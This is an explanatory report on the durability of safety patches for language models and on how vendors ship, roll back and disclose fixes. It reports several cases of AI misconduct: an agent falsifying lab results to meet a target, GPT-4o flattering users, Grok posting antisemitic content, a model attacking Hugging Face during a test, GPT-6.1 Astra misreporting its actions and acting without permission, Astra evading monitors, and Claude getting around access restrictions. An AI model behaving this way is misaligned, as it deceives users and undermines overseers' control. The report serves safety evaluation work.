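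A fix that attackers can eventually defeat may still be worth releasing if it makes attacks slower and harder. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported finding jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests in every system it tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one model, but breaking another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

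Patches are best at closing publicly known weaknesses, so they may have contributed to this improvement. The comparison can't show how much, because companies had also added other protections. Both tests involved requests for help with biological weapons, which vendors defend against especially well. For other kinds of request, the institute often found jailbreaks much more easily.

How long a fix protects a model also depends on how quickly the vendor notices the next jailbreak. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the work. At Sangfor's usual repair speed, an attacker who spent 7 hours on a jailbreak could use it for at least 16 hours, plus the time before anyone noticed it.

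### Removing a patch and wearing it away

An operator can remove a policy patch, a steering vector or an unmerged LoRA adapter in one step. This helps if the patch causes problems, but it also lets anyone who controls the software running the model leave the patch out. Only the vendor can do this on its own servers, but any user can do it with a downloaded model. The AI Security Institute points out that developers can't patch an open model's jailbreaks after release because they no longer host its weights. They can publish a fix, but they can't make users install it.

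A patch merged into the weights is harder to remove, but later training can gradually undo its effect. To find out whether someone has removed a patch, an operator can check whether the software loads it. But a patch can still be present and no longer work, so the operator also has to test how the model behaves.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, give the clearest evidence of this. They wrote steering edits permanently into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned every weight of the models on ordinary data. One edit removed refusals, so it was the reverse of a safety patch. The table shows how often each model refused 100 harmful prompts:

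| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Glass and colleagues measure how much of an edit's effect survives with

*P* = (refusals before the edit − refusals after fine-tuning) / (refusals before the edit − refusals after the edit)

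For Llama-3.2-3B after supervised fine-tuning, this is (97 − 63) / (97 − 8), or 0.38. The average over the five models was 0.31, so the edit lost 69% of its effect. After reinforcement learning, it lost only 2%. The two kinds of training used different data, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally weakens the edit less. Only about one in a thousand of the supervised examples was a refusal, but that was apparently enough to make the models refuse much more often again.

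Fine-tuning hardly changed the edit itself. Glass and colleagues compared how strongly the weights wrote along the refusal direction before the edit, after it and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning restored an average of 0.4% of what the edit had removed, and at most 0.8%. The models had learned to refuse in some other way. A vendor that inspected only the weights would have concluded that the edit was intact.

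A safety patch adds refusals instead of removing them, so the 69% doesn't directly apply to it. The same researchers also made an edit that strengthened a behaviour, giving short answers, using the same mathematical form as the Safety Direction Adapter. After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models still gave answers at least as short as before, but Qwen3-14B kept 29% of the effect and SOLAR-10.7B kept none. A vendor therefore can't assume an edit that lasts on one model will last on another.

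### Why added safety is easier to lose

Safety that developers add late may be more fragile than a model's original alignment. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), four models that extra fine-tuning had made safer all lost that added safety after further training on 400 harmless conversations. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, one model went from 0.09 to 0.83 and another from 0.08 to 0.91. Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its vendor's safety training, scored only 0.12 after the same further training. A weight patch is also a late addition, so there is reason to test whether it survives fine-tuning, even when the model's older refusals are known to.

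*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) presents a contrasting case, in which developers taught a model to reflect on safety during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The attack success rate was near zero after fine-tuning on harmless data and stayed low after harmful fine-tuning, which pushed two comparison models above 75%. However, all the models had about 30 of their own earlier training examples mixed into the new data, and the safety-trained model also used a modified chat format designed to reduce forgetting. Early safety training may help, but this result doesn't show how well the effect would last without those precautions.

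Safety lost through fine-tuning is often easy to restore, which suggests that fine-tuning suppresses it more than it erases it. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 10 safety examples reduced the attack success rate to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Even a fixed prefix, with no further training, reduced the rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 85.7% to 34.9% in one setup and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The prefix contained no safety knowledge, so the model must still have had some.

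A vendor could therefore give customers a small set of examples to train the model on after they fine-tune it. This should work best for refusals that the model learned thoroughly in its original alignment. If a patch addresses a failure that alignment never covered, the model may have no earlier refusal behavior to recover. Repairing models with a single refusal, described earlier, also gave mixed results, which is another reason not to expect a full recovery every time.

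Customers can also choose training data that weakens safety less. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on its own answers to the training questions instead of the dataset's answers. Safety fell much less, so most of the damage came from the new content rather than the process of fine-tuning. The researchers also repeated each training run with five random seeds and found that a single run could have led them to a different conclusion. The result of one fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence of whether a patch has lasted.

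When fine-tuning removes a fix, the old failure may return in a different form. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) gives an example involving edits to facts rather than safety. An edit changed a model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". A test that only looked for "Paris" would have missed that the edit was gone. Similarly, a model that has lost a toxicity patch might produce a different kind of toxic text than users first reported.

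### Reusing a detachable patch on a changed model

Vendors can avoid some of this weakening by adding the patch after the customer's fine-tuning, as with TRACE and the Safety Direction Adapter. The patch then stays as the vendor made it, but the model has changed. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), researchers took a refusal direction from the original Llama-2-7b-chat and wrote it into a version fine-tuned on medical data. The success rate of one attack fell from 31% to 4%, so the old direction still worked. But fine-tuning can change which layer is best for the direction, so a patch that always uses the original layer may do worse. Results from one medical model also don't show how well this works on other models, since Han and Takahashi found that refusal directions differ greatly among some related models.

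Nobody seems to have published a similar test of policy patches. A researcher could easily run one by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on several customers' data, putting the same 50 vectors in front of each request and measuring the toxic rate again. The vectors were trained to work with particular weights, so even small changes to them could alter how the model responds to the vectors. Retraining the patch for each customer would be practical for ten customers but not for ten thousand.

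### Compressing a patched model

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. It rounds each weight to the nearest value the format allows, which can distort a weight patch. Suppose the allowed values are 0.05 apart. If the patch raises a weight from 0.212 to 0.218, the change disappears because both values round to 0.20. If it raises a weight from 0.223 to 0.229, the change becomes about eight times as large because the values round to 0.20 and 0.25. Over millions of weights these errors partly cancel out, so the patch as a whole may still work.

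Quantization does affect a model's built-in safety, but unevenly. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compressed Qwen3-4B in three ways and gave each version 300 harmful requests and 300 requests that invited deception:

| Version | Harmful requests fulfilled | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 14.7% | 42.7% |
| 8 bits | 13.3% | 47.0% |
| AWQ, which protects the most important weights | 11.0% | 45.3% |
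| Plain 4-bit rounding | 19.0% | 53.7% |

Only plain 4-bit rounding increased compliance with harmful requests, and the increase was 13 requests out of 300, which could be chance. The increase in deceptive answers is clearer. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, plain 4-bit rounding appeared to do much more damage, raising the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 56.7% to 77.6%. However, 42% of the model's answers were incoherent after compression, up from 3% before. When asked for an insult, for example, it went into a loop about not "insinuating" anything. The automatic judge may have counted some of these incoherent answers as compliance.

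There is less evidence about fixes made before compression. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) describes an edit that removes hazardous knowledge from a model. After the edit, the model correctly answered 24.4% of four-option questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. Compressing the edited model to 8 bits raised this to 25.4%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so the edit survived. Making the edit after compression gave almost the same score, 25.1%. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for safety patches, because an edit that removes knowledge may respond to compression differently from one that adds refusals.

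A vendor can patch the compressed model directly, so that the patch doesn't have to survive compression. Arif and colleagues trained their harmful-request patches this way, on models already in a 4-bit format. *Q-resafe* (2025) presents a weight patch designed for compressed models. It builds preference pairs from the uncompressed model's answers, uses that model as the reference model, and applies DPO to update only the weights that matter most for safety. *Q-realign* (2026) combines compression and repair in one step. On a model fine-tuned on data that was 5% harmful, this reduced a harmfulness score from 40.4 to 7.9, so compression can improve safety if it is designed to.

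These results don't show what happens when a customer compresses a model after receiving a policy patch trained for the full-precision version, and that combination also seems to be untested. The patch is small enough to leave unrounded, but compression would change the model that uses it.

### Merging a patched model with another

People often merge models by averaging their weights, for example to combine one that is good at code with one that is good at German. If a patched model has weights *W* + Δ*W* and someone averages it with the unpatched model *W*, giving the patched one a share *m*, the result is

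(1 − *m*)*W* + *m*(*W* + Δ*W*) = *W* + *m*Δ*W*

An equal mix therefore keeps the patch at half strength, which doesn't always give half the protection. In the earlier two-number example, the model refuses when the first number is above 4. Adding half the refusal vector moves the jailbreak only from (2, 1) to (3.5, 1.5), so the model still complies.

Whether a model stays safe after merging depends largely on the model it is merged with. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested ten merges, each made from a pair of aligned models for different tasks. All ten still complied with almost no plain harmful requests, presumably because both models in each pair refused them. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own pretrained versions, which had no instruction training. As the pretrained share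 grew, scores on a test of toxic text worsened, then levelled off at about the pretrained models' scores.

Merging is more likely to remove a patch for one failure than to remove general refusals, because the other model probably lacks the patch even if it is well aligned. Neither experiment covers this case. A policy patch can't be merged into the weights, so whoever merges the models would have to reattach it to the merged model and test it there.

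### Changing the prompt or the agent's memory

Operators change their system prompts far more often than they retrain models, but there seems to be no published test of whether a safety patch still works with a system prompt that its developers didn't use. The closest evidence is about a different problem. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that small models became less safe after learning from larger ones, and remained less safe when researchers formatted the conversation differently. The loss of safety therefore didn't depend on one format, but this is only weak evidence about whether a safety patch would work across formats.

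Policy patches may be particularly sensitive to the system prompt. When Arif and colleagues joined two patches, the bias patch lost most of its effect if the toxicity patch came between it and the request. A long system prompt in the same position could have a similar effect. A vendor can easily check this by running the same test prompts with its largest customers' system prompts.

Some AI agents (systems in which a model carries out tasks with tools) also save notes, rules and reusable procedures to consult later, so their behaviour can change even when nobody changes the weights or the system prompt. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence about whether repairs last once such agents resume learning. They distinguish between stopping an event and repairing its cause. For example, a guardrail might block an agent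 from sending a customer's data to a stranger, but the instruction to send it could remain in the agent's memory. If the agent has copied that instruction into a procedure, deleting the original note wouldn't be enough either. Testing such a repair means letting the agent keep working and checking again later.

### Replacing the model with a new version

Safety doesn't always improve from one version of a model to the next, even though a new version might be expected to include every earlier fix. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 tasks in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to reach a target. In one task, the target was to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of those on file qualified. One agent altered the laboratory results of 25 others to make them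 eligible. Each task had two forms, one in which the agent was told to reach the target and one in which it only had an incentive to. Four models rated how serious each violation was, and the median score determined whether a run counted as deliberate rule-breaking.

The researchers, who have since updated the paper with 2026 models, ran the same tasks on an older and a newer model from each of nine families:

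| Family | Versions | Older model | Newer model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
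| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

Rule-breaking fell in five model families and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are statistically clear. Each model had at most 80 valid runs, and the changes for Kimi and Claude are each a difference of one run. The average severity of violations fell clearly for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini, so these families may have improved more than the change in how often they broke rules suggests.

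Even a minor update can make a model easier to attack. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), matched jailbreak tests succeeded 5.76% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% on its point release, Fable 5.1. The point release wiped out Fable 5's improvement over Opus 4.8, although the Fable 5.1 tests used a different attacking model. More capable models aren't reliably harder to attack. The AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attacks.

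An average improvement can also hide a regression on one kind of failure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) studied the security of code written by 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases of each family. The models wrote 380,800 programs in five programming languages, and the researchers tested whether each program worked and resisted an attack. In every family, the newest release wrote more working, secure code than the first. But the newest proprietary models did worse than their predecessors on some errors in handling memory and whole numbers.

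The researchers also track the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and are secure. If a new version raises the first share from 60% to 80% and the second from 40% to 58%, it writes secure code more often, but the gap grows from 20 to 22 points. A user who accepts any program that works would then receive more insecure programs than before. All seven families narrowed the gap on at least one measure, but none closed it. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that vendors compare each version with its predecessor separately for every type of weakness, and that developers repeat their security checks each time they change models.

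### Testing whether a particular fix was lost

None of these comparisons shows that a new version lost a particular patch. The benchmarks cover broad behaviour, while a patch may address one jailbreak that none of them includes. The published results also don't show which patches the older models had. A new version can do worse for other reasons, such as different training data or a greater ability to find loopholes. Li, Fung and colleagues state that their benchmark can't support claims about what caused a change. A rising score also doesn't prove that every fix survived, as the code study shows.

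A direct test of whether a new version keeps a fix would use the prompt that exposed the original failure, many variants of it and similar harmless prompts. The vendor would run each prompt several times on the old version without the patch, the old version with it and the new version, using the same settings and judge throughout. The harmless prompts would show whether the new version refuses far more often in general, which could make it appear to have kept the fix.

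Suppose the old version gave harmful answers to 40% of the variants without the patch and 5% with it, and the new version gives them to 38%. The failure has returned. To find out whether this is part of a general decline, the vendor can run the same comparison on similar failures that it found in the same way but never patched. If *f* is the share of harmful answers, the loss specific to the patch is

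(*f*(new) − *f*(old)) for the patched failure − (*f*(new) − *f*(old)) for the unpatched failures

where "old" is the patched old version in both cases. If the unpatched failures rise from 30% to 33%, the result is 33 − 3, or 30 points, which points to a lost fix. If they rise from 30% to 63%, the result is zero, and the new version has become less safe in general.

Even a large difference doesn't explain how the fix was lost. The vendor may have left the patch's examples out of the new version's training data, or included them and then undone the fix in later training. Training another copy of the new version with those examples would help distinguish the two. Retraining a leading model could be very expensive, but the vendor could first try a short round of fine-tuning on the examples. If that removes the failure without making the model refuse more harmless requests, the vendor has a usable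 repair, whatever the cause.

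## How vendors ship, withdraw and record fixes

After a fix passes the vendor's tests, the vendor has to ship it to users and be able to withdraw it if it causes harm. Software companies routinely do both, and Arif and colleagues present policy patches as the equivalent for language models. The comparison fits some steps much better than others.

### Following a fault from report to repair

Suppose an online shop charges customers twice if they double-click "Pay". An engineer double-clicks, sees the second charge, finds the code responsible and changes it. Existing tests then check that the rest of the shop still works, and the company releases the change under a new version number.

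A model fault is hard to reproduce because it is a tendency across many inputs, and the same prompt can produce different answers. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful answers. The engineer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A model also has no single faulty line to correct. A weight patch changes numbers that affect other answers too, and it usually lowers the failure rate without bringing it to zero. Regressions are harder to judge as well. A payment test passes or fails, but if the refusal rate for harmless requests rises from 3% to 5%, someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Ordinary software can be hard to test too, since some bugs appear only when two events coincide, and engineers may need thousands of runs to catch them.

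The comparison holds best for the software around a model. An engineer can check today's system prompt against yesterday's and restore the old one. Rolling back the model itself is also simple in principle, but restoring the old weights brings back the old behaviour, including its faults.

Version numbers are less reliable. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year. All five kept the same name, so a user who complained about GPT-4o could not tell which version they had used.

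### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI released another GPT-4o update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it catered to users even when that was bad for them. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company did next.

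OpenAI staff monitored use of the new version for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says quickly reduced much of the harm. The company published no measurements of this effect and didn't consider the change sufficient. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got it back first. Paid subscribers were still waiting on Tuesday, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

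The problem came from combining several changes that each looked beneficial. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

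Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and user ratings for 10%, the honest answer wins by 0.67 to 0.54. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.58, even though the individual scores are the same.

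OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but user approval had helped cause the model's sycophancy, so this test was badly suited to detecting it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results. The company later called this the wrong decision.

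The rollback may not have removed the whole problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March, before the April update, from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and believed it understood them as no person ever had. If the problem already existed then, the rollback would have restored a milder form of it.

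OpenAI later retired GPT-4o altogether. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), links the retirement to eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The entry doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

In its first public explanation, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the post "relatively thin". He much preferred the detailed account of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). There, OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance and that its release notes had given too little information. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to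 let behaviour problems block a launch, and to describe the known limitations of even small updates.

### The wrong instructions in Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users on the social network X. Over the holiday weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI changed Grok's published system prompt. According to PolitiFact, the new text told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

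At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that feeds instructions to Grok. According to the company's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update unexpectedly brought back outdated instructions. eWeek reports that one of them told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Others told it to match the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

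xAI responded by switching Grok's replies off, 16 hours after the update. It then removed the outdated code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt on GitHub, a site where anyone can compare successive versions of a file. The company blamed the instructions and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder.

It is difficult to tell whether removing the instructions would have been enough, because xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, so Grok's later behaviour reflects both a new model and a new prompt. The cause is also less certain than xAI suggested. The published prompt had already encouraged politically incorrect claims before the code update, so both changes may have contributed. Running the same posts through Grok 3 with each set of instructions separately would have helped distinguish their effects.

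A published system prompt is a useful record of changes, but it may be incomplete. If the outdated instructions came from separate code, as xAI says, someone who read only the published prompt might not have seen them. A complete record would include all the text the model receives.

xAI had already had a problem with an unchecked change in May 2025, when an employee bypassed the company's code review and modified Grok. Grok then inserted false claims about crimes against white South Africans into unrelated conversations. xAI promised measures to make Grok more transparent and reliable, but they didn't prevent the July failure. By 15 July the company had changed the prompt again to address a different fault. Grok 4 sometimes looked up the opinions of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, when users asked what it thought (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025).

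A prompt change can reach every user within minutes, which made it OpenAI's quickest fix for its model's flattery. Because a bad prompt change can spread just as quickly, prompt changes need the same review and testing as changes to the model.

### Two cases from 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessor at persisting with difficult tasks. However, it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to proceed without asking for permission, sometimes even using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

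Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and not giving up too easily. The two regressions may therefore have been side effects of fixing laziness. Here a model became more helpful but also less careful, which is the reverse of the over-refusal that safety patches often cause.

The decision to cancel the launch is consistent with what OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update. In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches, but in 2026 deception was one reason it cancelled the launch of a flagship model before any customer had used it. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with its next flagship release on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation.

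The other case concerns quality, not safety, but it shows how hard it can be to trace a fault. In early 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three separate changes in the programming tool Claude Code and two related products. One changed how much the model reasons by default, another accidentally discarded its earlier reasoning, and the third added a system prompt instruction meant to make it less wordy.

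Anthropic had resolved all three by 20 April, in version 2.1.116, after investigating for about a month. Developers who used the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so a test of the model alone could have found nothing wrong. The version number gives users a simple way to check whether they have the fix, which the GPT-4o updates did not offer.

### Hosted and downloaded models

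OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it could reverse the GPT-4o update without any of the service's roughly 500 million weekly users having to install anything. A vendor that holds every copy of a model can also withdraw it entirely. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack took place during a test of AI models' hacking abilities.

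A safeguard on a centrally controlled model can miss some users, because requests can reach the model by several routes. For 11 months, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off on a route used by contractors, and 133 million exchanges went through without them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, took these figures from the company's own risk report. A vendor that adds a guardrail should send test requests through every route, including internal ones.

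Operators who run downloaded weights have to install each fix themselves and can later remove it. Small patches are quick to download, but the vendor may not know who has the model, and people who downloaded a fine-tuned or merged version may not realise that the fix concerns them.

The vendor of an open model cannot roll back copies that users have downloaded, but users can return to an older version if they have kept the file. In a comment on the GPT-4o case published by the Marketing AI Institute, a speaker named Roetzer said that nobody could have rolled back an open model, which is true only of the vendor. Users of an open model can also refuse a bad update, whereas ChatGPT's users received the flattering version automatically. A hospital that has tested a downloaded model can keep that version for years, but it has to watch for new fixes itself.

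### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the vendor gives the new version to a small group of users first and adds more only if no serious problem appears. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra this way in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model on the first day, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

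The size of each stage determines which faults it can reveal. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a stage with 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of showing it. A million conversations would almost certainly include it, but someone would still have to notice it. OpenAI had also tried its sycophantic update on a small group. A larger group might not have helped, because the company was measuring whether users liked the answers.

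Before the first stage, a vendor can run a regression suite, a stored set of tests based on earlier failures. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI checks that every jailbreak from its previous rounds of testing is still covered. It also built a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. Models received the hardest tasks from the original hacking test, some of which may have been impossible, in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, tried to do so in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

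A test based on the situation in an incident, rather than the exact commands used, is harder for a model to pass by learning to avoid one forbidden action. But it covers only one kind of situation. A regression suite shows that known failures have not returned under the tested conditions, and it needs new tests after every incident. It should also include harmless cases that resemble each failure, as PatchBench does.

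A vendor may release a model despite a known regression. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it broke safety restrictions less often overall, and added monitoring to all uses of the model that involve tools. The regressions in GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, were in how the model ordinarily behaved toward users.

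### Deciding when to roll back

A vendor can reduce arguments about a bad release by setting a numerical limit in advance. Sangfor does this in the release rule for its guardrail, but OpenAI gives no such number in its account of the GPT-4o rollback.

A numerical rule needs enough traffic to be reliable. Suppose the old version gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 requests and the new one to 2 in 1,000. With 10,000 answers from each, the vendor would expect about 10 harmful answers from the old version and 20 from the new one. Chance typically shifts that difference by about 5 or 6, so the evidence is weak. With 100,000 answers from each, the expected counts are 100 and 200, and chance typically shifts the difference by only about 17, so the new version is clearly worse.

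Waiting for 100,000 answers is reasonable if the fault is mild rudeness, but not if a single answer could help someone make a weapon. A severe failure may justify a rollback after one confirmed case. The GPT-4o case also shows why a rule shouldn't depend on numbers alone, since the experts' concerns were more reliable than the user tests. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such concerns, even when its measurements look good.

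Rolling back a whole model also removes the improvements that came with it. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it also had to withdraw improvements to memory and more recent data. A vendor that ships a fix as a detachable adapter or policy patch can remove only that fix, provided nobody has since tuned other parts of the system to work with it. The vendor first has to consider whether the original failure is worse than the patch's side effect. It may need a temporary guardrail while it prepares a better patch.

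### Keeping a record and disclosing flaws

A vendor investigating a bad answer needs to know which weights, patches, system prompt and guardrail produced it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend versioned logs for this purpose, with personal information removed where necessary. They also list mechanisms for undoing changes as one of an agent's basic safeguards.

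Public records are less complete. The GPT-6.2 system card has a change log, but published results can change without much notice. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had altered some of GPT-6 Astra's scores after launch, including a coding score that rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. That difference is negligible. More seriously, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card omitted the number of questions in one test of false statements. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether a later version has really improved.

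Each publicly catalogued software vulnerability gets a CVE number (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that vendors and customers know they are discussing the same flaw. CVE numbers can work for AI products too. Qi and colleagues describe CVE-2025-32711, or EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft could patch it like other software flaws.

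A CVE number suits a flaw in a particular product with a definite fix. It is harder to assign one to a tendency such as flattery, which varies in strength and may exist to some degree in every model. A jailbreak is in between, because people can describe the technique precisely, but its success rate varies by model and version. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which could at least help vendors decide which to fix first.

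For now, companies largely choose their own form of disclosure. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, a risk report every three to six months and, increasingly, separate reports on particular behaviours. One of these, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around access restrictions. Anthropic notified the US government agencies whose websites were involved but didn't name the organisations publicly, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Leaving out the names makes the report harder for outsiders to check. After more serious incidents in July, the company planned an independent review with the evaluator METR, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

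Legal reporting duties mostly cover severe incidents. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The Act defines these incidents by their consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to health and disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Neither reporting rule sets a deadline for the fix, and neither would usually cover a newly discovered jailbreak that has caused no harm.
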